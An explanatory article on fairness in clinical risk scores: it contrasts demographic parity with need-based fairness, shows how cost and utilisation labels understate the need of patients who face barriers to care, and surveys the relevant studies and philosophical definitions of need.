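# Demographic parity and need-based fairness in clinical risk prediction, and how utilisation proxies distort scores

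## Clinical risk scores, their labels and the care they allocate

A clinical risk score is a number from a statistical model that predicts an outcome for one patient, such as death, hospital admission or a year of heavy spending. Hospitals, insurers and public health services use these scores to rank people and select some of them for care that is too scarce to give to everyone. Whether the selection is fair depends on the test applied. Demographic parity requires the score to select different groups of patients at equal rates. Need-based fairness requires it to track how much people need the care, whatever their group. A score can pass one test and fail the other, and the second is much harder to apply because health systems seldom record need itself. They record the care people received and what it cost, and many models predict one of those instead. People who face obstacles to seeing a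 doctor use less care than equally ill people who face none, so a model that predicts the use of care will tend to score them too low.

### How a score is made

Every risk score is built from the records of a large set of past patients. The developer collects facts about each patient over some period, usually a year, such as age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and perhaps spending. These facts are the features. The developer also looks up a recorded outcome for each patient, called the label, which the model has to predict. A fitting procedure then finds the weights on the features that bring the predictions as close as possible to the labels. The developer can use those weights to score new patients whose outcomes are still in the future. A prospective model takes its label from a later period than its features, while a concurrent model takes both from the same period and explains spending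 more than it forecasts it.

Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg (2016), in *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance*, a primer for the Society of Actuaries, give the usual form as a linear regression:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + e

Here the x's are one person's features, the b's are the weights, y is the person's annual spending divided by the population average, and e is the part of y that the features don't explain. A person with average spending has a y of 1.0. If average spending is $6,000 and the model predicts $15,000 for a patient, that patient's score is 2.5.

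In *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, Berg, Hicks and colleagues (2026) linked a health survey of 42,049 adults in Trøndelag county, Norway, to the national registries of primary and specialist care. Their model's label was whether a person was in the top quarter of total healthcare costs in the year after the survey. Its features were 29 survey items (such as pain, smoking, type of work and self-rated health), an index of illness built from primary care diagnoses, and the quartile of the person's healthcare costs in the year before the survey. Those earlier costs were among the important predictors. The model performed almost as well when they applied it unchanged to 20,942 people in Tromsø. XGBoost, a machine learning method, did no better than ordinary logistic regression.

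The choice of label determines what a risk score means. Hileman and colleagues warn that a model designed to predict one outcome, such as death, may not suit another, such as medical spending.

### From a score to a place in a programme

Clinical risk scores are typically used for care management. *Charlson comorbidity health analytics* (Charlson, Wells and Hollenberg, 2026) describes the intended patients as people with several serious chronic conditions, whom a standard 15-minute primary care visit followed by specialist referrals cannot serve. They need longer and more frequent physician visits, coaching in self-care, follow-up until they are stable, and often help with social problems. A care management programme provides this through dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, but it is expensive and has few places.

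The simplest selection rule gives extra care to everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes this as R(x) > t, where R(x) is the risk of a person with features x. The threshold t can come from the budget or from weighing false positives against false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weighing with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often operate extensively when that chance reaches 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a malignant tumour. If a budget instead limits a programme to 500 places, the 500 people with the highest scores get them, and the 500th-highest score determines t. This sets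 the threshold without anyone deciding how many mistakes are tolerable, and each person admitted takes a place that someone else could have had.

In many programmes, a clinician reviews the algorithm's results before patients are selected. *Implementing a hybrid approach to select patients for care management* describes a process in which an algorithm searches insurance claims for patients who may be at high risk, and physicians and nurse care managers then choose from its list. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a cost-predicting algorithm at a hospital that automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile and sent the cases of those above the 55th to their own doctors. Such review can remove people from the list or move them up it, but it does little for those whose scores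 were too low to reach it.

All this assumes that a place in a care programme benefits the patient, which is uncertain. Charlson and colleagues report that over several decades most programmes of this type, which selected patients by multiple chronic diseases, past admissions or high past costs, failed to reduce admissions or spending. They blame poor targeting. That may be right, but their study tests a score and not a programme, so it cannot rule out that the extra care often did little for the patients who received it.

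### Illness, need, care and cost

A patient's illness, need for care, receipt of care and cost are easily confused. For example, a bus driver whose diabetes has been out of control for two years is ill. He also needs care, in the sense that his condition gives him a claim to help that could bring his blood sugar down, though how to define need exactly is disputed. Whether he receives care depends on whether he can find an appointment outside his shifts and whether he trusts the clinic enough to go. The cost of his care depends on what he received and its price.

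A patient's illness, need for care, care received and cost can each differ from the next. A woman whose underactive thyroid is well controlled by a daily tablet is ill but does not need a care manager. A patient may receive a second scan only because the second hospital could not see the first scan. Two patients may receive identical care at different cost, because providers bill different amounts and insurers may pay all or only part of the bill.

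Health records capture payments almost completely and the care behind them nearly as well, but they capture illness only in part and have no field for need. *Medication, Diagnostic, and Cost Information as Predictors of High-Risk Patients* (2009), a study of models used to pick people for care management, notes that a diagnosis in an insurance claim is usually correct, but that claims miss some of the people who have the disease. Records contain no code for a disease that no clinician has seen.

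A developer who wants to predict need must therefore find a stand-in, or proxy label, and the most common is cost. Every proxy contains error. If the error is larger for some kinds of patients than for others, the label is biased, and a model that predicts the label accurately will reproduce the bias. The bus driver who never gets to the clinic has unmet need, meaning need that has not led to care and so leaves little or no trace in care records.

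### Why cost became the usual label

Cost is an attractive target for prediction partly because of how insurers collect data. Morid and Sheng (2025), in *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, describe an imaginary patient who makes six visits on three days to two medical providers and a pharmacy. The providers turn the visits into five claims, each with a date, codes for diagnoses, procedures or drugs, and an amount of money. The claims leave out much, including the doctors' notes and the order of events within a day. But they give the insurer a history of the patient across all the providers who billed for her, which no single clinic has. Morid and Sheng give this as one of two reasons why cost prediction has relied wholly on claims. The other is that payers are the organisations most interested in predicting costs, and claims are the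 data they hold.

Such data are cheap to use because someone has already paid to collect them for another purpose. They also look complete. Berg and colleagues had to impute missing survey answers, whereas their registries had no missing data on healthcare use. But the registries were complete only as records of care delivered. A person who saw no doctor all year enters such a dataset with a cost of zero, and the fitting procedure treats that zero like any other value. Some datasets omit such people entirely. Charlson and colleagues, for example, included only insurance beneficiaries with at least one claim.

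Cost is also close to what payers care about. Morid and Sheng cite an estimate that around 5% of the US population accounts for about half of the country's health spending; in the Norwegian data, the top quarter accounted for 83.5%. An organisation that hopes to save money by helping people early therefore has a reason to predict who will be in the high-spending group. Sicker people also cost more on average, and cost allows conditions as different as stroke and schizophrenia to be compared on one scale, which no laboratory test can do.

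Another reason is that insurers needed cost predictions to set payments before anyone used them to allocate nursing care. Under capitation, a payer gives a health plan or provider a fixed sum per patient per year, adjusted for how expensive each patient is likely to be. Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, pays private plans this way. Cost is then exactly what the payer needs to predict. It becomes a proxy for need only when a health system uses the same kind of score to decide who should get help.

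By then the industry had settled on cost as the standard for judging risk scores. In *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, Hileman and Steele (2016) compared 42 models from ten suppliers, all by how well they predicted or explained medical spending. They left out the predictions of hospital admission that some suppliers had begun to offer. A health system could use the comparison to find the product that best forecast spending, but not the one that best identified sick patients. Liu and colleagues argue that the cost label, which a machine learning researcher might attribute to naivety, follows naturally from how institutions generate data, since health services collect much of theirs for billing.

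Doubts about using cost in risk prediction are nearly as old as the practice, but they did not always extend to its use as the label. The 2009 study of care management models, which used claims from about 2.3 million insured American adults, described cost as easy to obtain and reasonably accurate but lacking in clinical relevance. It proposed predicting from diagnoses and medicines instead of past spending, and the patients those models ranked in the top 1% did have more chronic disease. But every model in the comparison, including the clinical ones, used the next year's charges as its label.

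De Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management*, recommend combining predicted cost with a clinical assessment of need. Focusing narrowly on the heaviest users may overlook many people with future needs, according to a study from Singapore, *Ensemble Machine Learning Models for Predicting Patients With High Usage*. Programmes can also do without a cost forecast. Medicare, for example, pays practices for a form of enhanced primary care under billing codes that distinguish patients with at most one serious chronic condition from those with two or more (CMS, *Advanced Primary Care Management Services*).

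### Measures of performance

Several measures describe how a score behaves once a threshold is set. The selection rate is the share of a group that the score selects for care. The base rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of the group that has the outcome or the need. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the score selects, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it selects. Positive predictive value is the share of selected people who have the outcome.

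Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients, which is its selection rate, and missed 67% of those who had sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33%.

The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic:

selection rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

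In a group with a base rate of 30%, a score with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% correctly selects 18% of the group and mistakenly selects 7%. The selection rate is 25%, and the positive predictive value is 18/25, or 72%.

Two further measures need no threshold. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk will go on to have the outcome. Discrimination concerns only how the model ranks people. Its usual measure, the C-statistic, is the probability that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the C-statistic unchanged, although the predictions would be far too low. A programme that fills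 a fixed number of places from the top of the ranking would also still select the same people. But if the error affected only one group, its members would move down the list and could miss out on places.

All of these measures compare scores against an outcome, and evaluators usually use the label as that outcome. The Norwegian model had a C-statistic of 0.79 where Berg and colleagues developed it and 0.78 in Tromsø, with good calibration in both places. Those are respectable figures for identifying people who will be expensive, but the model's sensitivity for need is a separate measure that can't be calculated from costs alone.

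### Two groups and 150 places

A hypothetical example helps show what different tests of fairness require. Suppose a health system serves two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. Care management is needed by 100 people in group A and 200 in group B, but the programme has only 150 places.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| In need | 100 | 200 | 300 |
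| Not in need | 900 | 800 | 1,700 |
| Base rate of need | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Each person in this population is either in need or not, and everyone in need has an equal claim to a place in the programme. The health system does not know who is in need; it has only risk scores. If it fills the programme, it selects 7.5% of the two groups combined, whichever score it uses. Even an error-free score would leave 150 people in need without a place.

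## What demographic parity asks of a risk score

Demographic parity compares how often a risk score selects people from different groups. Let Ŷ be 1 if the score selects a person and 0 if it doesn't, and let G be the person's group. (Most papers write A for the group, but A is already the name of one of the two groups in the population of 2,000 above.) The score satisfies demographic parity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

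The selection rate is then the same in both groups, and Ŷ is statistically independent of G (Ŷ ⊥ G). The formula has no term for need, illness or any recorded outcome. Since groups A and B have 1,000 members each, a programme with 150 places satisfies parity by taking any 75 people from each.

### Variants of the definition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call the criterion statistical parity and allow the two rates to differ by up to a tolerance ε. Evaluators can also express the gap as a ratio, which matters when selection is rare. Rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 50% and 51%, but in the first case members of one group are twice as likely to get a place. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe a ratio version that its proposers linked to the "80% rule" in US legal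 writing, under which one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. According to Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review of 63 fairness metrics, the 80% rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture US law on disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group.

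Selection rates depend on the threshold. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had two thresholds, and a score could select two groups at equal rates at the higher one but at very unequal rates at the lower. A stricter version of parity requires the distribution of scores R to be the same in every group (R ⊥ G), so that equal shares of each group lie above any threshold. A looser version requires only that average scores be equal. Two groups can have the same average even though one of them has most of the very high scores, and that group will then get most of the places.

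Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect that justifies different treatment. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) credits the idea to work by Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders in 2011. If E stands for the legitimate factor, the requirement is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, E = e) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, E = e) for every value e

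*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example from criminal justice, in which courts should detain equal shares of black and white defendants who have the same number of prior convictions. In care management, the conditioning variable E might be age. Suppose a score selects 5% of people under 65 and 20% of people aged 65 and over, in both groups. If 10% of one group and 30% of the other are 65 or over, the overall selection rates are 6.5% and 9.5%. The score therefore fails ordinary parity, although it meets the conditional version because the two groups have equal selection rates within each age band.

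The result then depends on which factors count as legitimate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that this choice lets a decision maker game the test, and recommends leaving it to domain experts or legal officers. At one extreme, E could be the score itself. Any rule with a single threshold would then pass, including one that ranks people by predicted cost, because two people with the same score get the same decision. At the other extreme, E could be need. Conditional parity would then be a need-based test, requiring equally needy people to have the same chance of a place whatever their group, and need is difficult to measure. Matos and colleagues recommend conditional parity provided that the legitimate factor and the group don't interact. A count of recorded diagnoses would fail that condition if the same count meant worse illness in one group than in the other.

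### The case for parity

Demographic parity came to medicine from other fields. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* traces it to a 2009 paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy and other early work on algorithmic fairness, and calls it arguably still the most widely studied criterion. The standard examples are jobs, loans and university places. Equal shares are a natural starting point for jobs because almost everyone who applies for one wants it. They need more justification for care managers, who are of little use to healthy people.

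A good defence of parity, though, is that an auditor can check it knowing only who was selected and which group each person belongs to. Sensitivity, calibration and the C-statistic also need an outcome, and a biased outcome makes a biased model look good. Matos and colleagues therefore consider measures like parity more appropriate where labels may encode inequities such as unequal access to care. They suggest that such a measure, applied during development, might have revealed the racial bias in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

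Parity also exposes exclusion that nobody intended. Developers often leave race or sex out of a model's features in the hope of making it neutral, but other features can carry the same information. A postcode can stand in for race, and a prescription for sex. Dwork and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of parity, grant that it neutralises such stand-ins, because it looks only at who ends up selected. Matos and colleagues describe a model that predicted which of nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients in seven US health systems would have surgery within a year. The gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions was 0.134 when the developers left out sensitive attributes and 0.038 when they put them in. Blindness to sex made the model less equal. (Whether it also made the model worse at finding the patients who needed surgery is a separate matter, which these figures can't settle.)

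Another argument is that a health system may trust its score to rank people within each group, but not to rank a member of group A against a member of group B. This could easily happen if barriers to care lowered everyone's recorded spending in one group by a similar proportion. Dwork and colleagues construct a procedure that enforces parity and treats similar people similarly within each group, but relaxes the similar-treatment requirement across groups. They remark that this makes sense if information about how members of different groups compare is less reliable. A simple version ranks each group separately and takes the top 75 from each, but this doesn't explain why the two groups should get the same number of places.

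### "We're all equal"

Demographic parity is usually justified by assuming that the groups are really the same. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) set out this assumption and its consequences in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish three spaces. The construct space holds the characteristics a decision should be based on, the observed space holds what the decision maker can measure, and the decision space holds the results. Their main example is a university that wants determined applicants but can only measure determination with a questionnaire. In care management, the construct is need, the observations are claims and test results, and the decisions are places in the programme.

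Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any guarantee of fairness requires an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two common ones. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements reflect the construct accurately. Under "we're all equal", every group has nearly the same distribution in the construct space, whatever the measurements show. In the simpler version of the second assumption given in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), the true outcome is independent of the group, even if the recorded outcome isn't. The paper's example is a population in which police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. Recorded reoffending would differ between the groups even if their true rates were the same, and a model trained on the records would learn the difference.

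Friedler and colleagues then prove that, under the "we're all equal" assumption, a decision rule that satisfies parity is non-discriminatory. They define discrimination as distortion between groups, relative to distortion within them, between the construct space and the decision space. If the groups start out close together in the construct space and parity leaves them close together in the decision space, the process as a whole can't have moved them far apart. The result is attractive because it holds however badly the records in between distort the groups, but it depends heavily on the assumption. Friedler and colleagues also note that if two groups really differ, and biased records exaggerate the difference, parity will still push their decisions together, and members of the group with the stronger claim will receive worse decisions than less qualified members of the other.

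The assumption can be read as a factual claim that the groups are alike, or as a moral claim that any differences between them come only from circumstances outside people's control and the decision should disregard them. The moral reading suits university admissions, where disadvantage lowers test scores and disregarding the difference helps the disadvantaged. It has the opposite effect in health care. Suppose damp housing gives one group more asthma. That group needs more asthma care, and the injustice of the cause hardly weakens its claim to that care. Treating the group as no sicker than its neighbours would give it fewer places than its illness warrants.

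So a defender of parity in care management has to rely on the factual reading, an empirical claim that may hold for one pair of groups and fail for another. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that many disputes over fairness measures are about empirical questions of this kind. People who seem to disagree about whether to protect individuals or groups often disagree about how much structural bias makes the data differ from people's true characteristics.

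### Parity in the two-group population

The groups in the population of 2,000 are not equal. The table compares parity with dividing the 150 places in proportion to need. The figures rest on the generous assumption that, within each group, every place goes to someone in need.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Places under parity | 75 | 75 | 150 |
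| Share of those in need who get a place | 75% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Places in proportion to need | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Share of those in need who get a place | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Under parity, a person in need has twice the chance of a place in group A as in group B. Both divisions help 150 people, so efficiency doesn't justify the unfairness; parity only moves 25 places from B to A. In a larger programme, it would also waste places. With 300 places, enough for everyone in need, parity would give 150 to each group. Fifty people in group A would get care management they didn't need, while 50 in group B who needed it went without.

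If each group had 150 people in need, selecting 75 from each would reach half of those in need in both groups. Whether parity is fair depends on the two base rates of need, which the health system doesn't know. Worse, a biased label can produce parity by itself. Suppose that half of the need in group B has never led to care and is missing from the records. The records would then list 100 people in need in each group. A model that predicted recorded need perfectly would select 75 from each, and an auditor who checked only parity would find nothing wrong.

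The generous assumption matters too, because parity places no condition on who is selected within a group. Suppose a score selects 75 people in need from group A but is useless in group B, where it selects 75 people at random. About 15 of those will be in need, or 7.5% of the 200 people in need in group B. The selection rates are still identical. Dwork and colleagues imagine an organisation deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group to build a case against that group, and they cite a report of firms that interviewed enough minority candidates to pass an audit but took less care to invite the best ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that the problem can also arise without malice, when a model has little or no training data from one group. That is the more likely cause in medicine, where a health system may have few records from people who rarely come in.

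Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. A programme could select all 75 of its group B members from the city and none from the villages. An evaluator can check smaller groups, such as rural women over 75, but the sample sizes shrink quickly. If the score selects 15 people from a subgroup of 200, the selection rate is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 12%. Matos and colleagues found that fairness metrics are rarely reported with such intervals.

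### Why an accurate model breaks parity

A perfect predictor of need selects everyone in need and nobody else, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. If one group has a base rate of 10% and another has 20%, the predictor violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a serious defect of the criterion, since a prediction that matches the actual outcome "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

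Imperfect models face the same difficulty. Take a score with the same sensitivity s and the same false positive rate f in both groups, and let b be a group's base rate. The formula for the selection rate in the previous section can be rearranged as f + (s − f)b. The gap between the groups is therefore

(s − f) × (b in group B − b in group A)

The division in proportion to need has a sensitivity of 50% and no false positives, so it selects 5% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 0.5 × 10, or 5 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the sensitivity, s, equals the false-positive rate, f. In the second case, people in need are no more likely to be chosen than people who aren't, so selection is no better than a lottery. A lottery for 150 places would reach only 22 or 23 of the 300 people in need. Dwork and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different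 argument. When groups differ greatly in the trait that matters, a rule that satisfies parity and also treats similar people alike across groups can do little except give everyone the same odds. Any more useful rule that satisfies parity has to treat equally needy people differently according to their group.

Parity of whole score distributions fails for a related reason. If a score is well calibrated in a group, its average there equals the group's base rate. The score would therefore average 0.1 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so its distributions in the two groups can't be identical. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reviews theoretical results showing that a model that fits each group well will violate parity when the prevalence of the label differs between groups. It adds that equal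 performance across groups is also an unreliable sign of fairness.

This arithmetic applies to the outcome the model predicts, which may not be need. An accurate model of cost has to violate parity whenever one group's care costs more than another's. An auditor can't tell from the violation alone whether the group with lower costs is healthier or just has trouble getting to a doctor.

### Experiments with a parity penalty

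In theory, enforcing parity will reduce a model's performance when base rates differ, but the theory doesn't show how much a real model would lose. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, carried out a large early test. They used hospital records from Stanford (198,644 patients), insurance claims from the US company Optum (8,074,571 patients) and intensive care records from a hospital in Boston (26,170 patients). They predicted three outcomes from the Stanford records, which were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days. From the claims they predicted only long stays and readmission, and from the intensive care records they predicted four outcomes concerning death and length of stay. They compared groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, except in the claims,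 which had no data on race. This gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (9 from Stanford, 4 from Optum and 12 from Boston).

Instead of minimising prediction error alone, Pfohl and colleagues trained their models to minimise

prediction error + λ × parity gap

where the parity gap measures how far each group's scores lie from those of the whole population. One version of the penalty compared only average scores and another compared the full distributions. When λ is zero, training ignores parity. As λ grows, training accepts worse predictions in exchange for more similar scores. They trained neural networks with ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. For comparison, they did the same with penalties for two other criteria, which compare groups only among people with the same recorded outcome.

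Without any penalty, the models violated parity but were well calibrated. In the Stanford readmission model, the average predicted risk was too high by less than one percentage point in every racial and ethnic group. Discrimination was much less even, with a C-statistic of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the other groups.

The parity penalty generally brought the score distributions together, as intended. Taken together, the penalties almost always reduced performance within groups, but the parity penalty did so less consistently than the others, and in some combinations it changed little. In the Stanford readmission model, with λ at 3.6, the C-statistic for Black patients even rose from 0.66 to 0.69. That gain is weak evidence, because the Stanford data had 7,813 Black patients, 5.8% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, and only a tenth of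 all patients were in the test set, so the comparison rests on about 45 readmissions.

Calibration followed no simple pattern either. The parity penalty often had little effect on calibration within groups compared with the other penalties, but in some combinations it did about as much damage. It could also make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups. This happened, mainly in a few groups, when the penalty was applied to age in the model of hospital deaths. The assumption that "we're all equal" does not hold for age and death. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, against 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89, so giving both groups the same scores must overstate the younger patients' risk or understate the older patients' risk.

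Ranking across groups is the most relevant result for a programme that fills its places from a single list. Pfohl and colleagues calculated how often a patient from one group who had the outcome ranked above a patient from another group who did not. This usually happened less often as λ rose. In some combinations the groups' figures converged, with at least one group's improving while others' worsened.

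Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty may exaggerate the trade-offs, and that a method which imposes parity as a strict constraint might lose less accuracy. A bigger problem for anyone interested in need is that length of stay and readmission both measure utilisation. If barriers keep some sick people from returning to hospital, a model that predicts readmission less accurately might track need better, but the experiments had no measure of need to test this. They are good evidence that parity reduces accuracy against recorded outcomes, but weak evidence on whether it could correct for a biased label. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that constraining a model to satisfy group criteria is insufficient for health equity and may work against it.

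### Parity as an alarm

Later work has mostly turned away from parity as a goal. Matos and colleagues advise using it "with caution", and only if the selection rate matters in practice, the threshold is appropriate and the groups don't differ in risk. The last condition is the "we're all equal" assumption applied to clinical risk. They prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to parity regardless of the consequences. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, object to judging fairness by predictions alone, because patients care about what happens to them afterwards. They studied UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections that its developers had revised to make it fairer across racial groups, and modelled the decisions that follow from its predictions and the value of the outcomes. The same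 objection applies to giving each group an equal share of places in a programme that may not help them.

Parity is more useful as a warning sign, because selection rates by group are easy to calculate and a large gap is a reason to look for an explanation. Matos and colleagues illustrate this with models that recommend prostate biopsies. The label is reliable here, since a biopsy shows whether a man has cancer, but they still suggest comparing how often a model recommends biopsy in different groups. Differences in known risk factors should explain any gap. If they don't, the developers may have overlooked a risk factor, or the data may over-represent some kinds of patients.

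For some groups, it is sensible to expect equal selection rates. If two clinics serve the same neighbourhoods but use different record software, their patients should be about equally ill, and a score that selects patients from one clinic at twice the rate is probably picking up a difference in the software. Equal need is seldom a safe assumption for groups defined by age, income or race, so the auditor needs outside evidence of need, such as a health survey that includes people who never see a doctor. If a survey found need to be twice as common in group B as in group A, a fair score should select people from B at about twice the rate, and equal rates would suggest a problem.

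## What need means, and how it differs from cost and benefit

Someone must decide what counts as need before a survey can find that it is twice as common in group B. Health economists and philosophers have proposed several definitions, which rank the same patients differently. "Need-based fairness" is therefore a descriptive phrase, not a standard technical criterion. It expresses the aim that care should go to people according to their need for it, but it does not specify how to define need or which statistical test to use. The formal tests in the next section all require a measure of need to be chosen first.

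### Need for what?

A claim of need is complete only when it says what the treatment is needed for. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* (2023), a philosophical paper, expresses need as a relation N(p, T, B), in which person p needs treatment T to obtain benefit B. The relation holds if the person's health falls short of some goal and the treatment would move it closer. In *Equity*, the health economist Culyer (2001) shows that "Anthony needs open-heart surgery", which sounds like a plain medical fact, assumes that the operation works, that nothing else would do as well, and that Anthony would want a longer life at whatever quality the surgery leaves him.

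A man dying of cancer may urgently need morphine but not a nurse to coach him in self-care. A score used to allocate places in a care management programme should therefore track need for care management.

### Severity, benefit and resources

The simplest definition of need is severity, so the worse a person's health, the greater their need. Norway and Sweden both officially consider severity when deciding which care to fund (Barra, Broqvist and colleagues, 2019, *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*). Norway measures severity in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of perfect health as 1 and a year of poor health as less.

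Even with an agreed unit, severity can be hard to define. In 2014 a Norwegian commission proposed measuring it by how far a person's total QALYs, past and future, would fall short of 80. In 2015 a second commission proposed counting only the future QALYs lost to the illness, compared with a healthy person of the same age. Suppose two people have been healthy until now, and an illness takes 5 of the 12 good years a 75-year-old woman could have expected and 5 of the 50 a 30-year-old man could have expected. On the 2015 measure their conditions are equally severe. On the 2014 measure he loses 5 QALYs and she loses none, because her total will still reach 82. Norway adopted the 2015 approach. Sweden bars the use of age in priority setting, and Swedish officials have generally seen that as an obstacle to this kind of measure.

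If need meant severity of illness, a patient whom no care could help would still count as needing it. Culyer argues that need differs from ill health, and that a person can need health care only if it would improve her health or slow its decline. This makes need depend on capacity to benefit, which is the difference between a person's expected health with care and without it. Because the comparison is between future states of health, past suffering counts only if it affects what care can now do.

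Culyer defines need as the resources, valued in money, that it would take to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit, using the most cost-effective treatment. This makes need an amount of care rather than an amount of health, so two people can need the same amount of care even if one of them will gain much more from it.

Four invented patients show how far the definitions diverge.

| Patient | QALYs lost to illness | QALYs care could restore | Cost of that care |
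|---|---|---|---|
| Untreatable brain disease | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| Heart failure | 8 | 1 | $30,000 |
| Uncontrolled diabetes | 6 | 3 | $9,000 |
| Cataract in one eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2,000 |

Ranking by severity puts the patient with brain disease first, ranking by capacity to benefit puts the patient with diabetes first, and ranking by resources puts the patient with heart failure first. A programme with one place that ranked by severity would give it to the patient with brain disease, the only one it could not help. Culyer considers allocation by initial ill health the most likely of these rules to produce gross inequity, because a programme that follows it can spend a great deal on people who gain nothing while others go without.

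Ranking patients by capacity to benefit correctly places the mildly ill patient with the cataract above the patient with the untreatable disease. It works less well when two people would gain equally from treatment but one is gravely ill and the other nearly well. Most people would help the sicker one first, but the two rank equally on capacity to benefit.

Under the resource definition, if the price of heart failure drugs doubled, the heart failure patient's need would roughly double too, though her claim to help would hardly be stronger. Culyer can fairly reply that his definition measures only how much care a person needs, and deliberately leaves open how much of it a health system ought to provide. But a programme that has to rank patients would still need some other measure of the strength of their claims.

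### Mixed definitions and the bruised shoulder

Since each simple definition fails on some pair of patients, it is natural to combine them. Hasman, Hope and Østerdal (2006), in *Health care need*, propose three interpretations of need, each built on a different intuition, and go on to discuss combined ones. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that a reasonable principle has to be a mixture:

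need = f(health shortfall, capacity to benefit)

If f is a plain sum, the patient with the untreatable disease scores 10 and the patient with the cataract scores 1, which brings back the problem with severity. Multiplying the two factors instead gives the untreatable patient a score of zero, as does the proviso, which Herlitz accepts, that a health need exists only where something can mitigate the ill health.

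Herlitz's main claim is that no choice of f will do for every case. He imagines Anna, who will be paralysed from the waist down unless she gets treatment, which would cure her completely. Ben has severe schizophrenia. He is much worse off than Anna, but treatment can improve his health only slightly. Herlitz gives Anna a shortfall of 20 and a capacity to benefit of 20, and Ben a shortfall of 50 and a capacity to benefit of 5. Suppose the best possible formula makes their needs equal. (Counting the shortfall at half weight would do it, since both then score 30.)

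Another patient, Charles, has the same injury as Anna and also a bruised shoulder, so his shortfall is 20.00001 and his need is greater than hers. If Anna's need equals Ben's, then Charles's must exceed Ben's as well. But Herlitz finds it incredible that a bruise could settle whether a paralysed person who can recover has a stronger claim than a man with schizophrenia who mostly can't. He concludes that Anna's and Ben's needs are not equal and that neither is greater, so the comparison between them is indeterminate.

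The argument depends on how much weight one gives to the intuition about the bruise. If two claims were exactly equal, adding a bruise to one should make it stronger. That may seem absurd only because nobody could ever be confident that the two were equal. Herlitz allows that the word "need" may be vague, as "bald" is. On any of these readings, nobody can say exactly how much a given severity outweighs a given benefit.

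Herlitz considers three responses to this problem and finds fault with each. Breaking ties by some further value, such as total welfare, can produce a cycle in which Anna has priority over Ben, Ben over Charles, and Charles over Anna. Setting the weights by decree treats some patients as less needy than others when they aren't. Leaving the choice to doctors makes a patient's chances depend on who is on duty and allows prejudice to influence the decision.

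A risk score puts everyone on a single scale, so it in effect imposes a fixed set of weights. If most of the illness in group A is curable and most of the illness in group B is severe and chronic, the weight on severity will determine which group is needier. Two evaluators who weight severity differently could then disagree about whether the same score was fair to the same patients.

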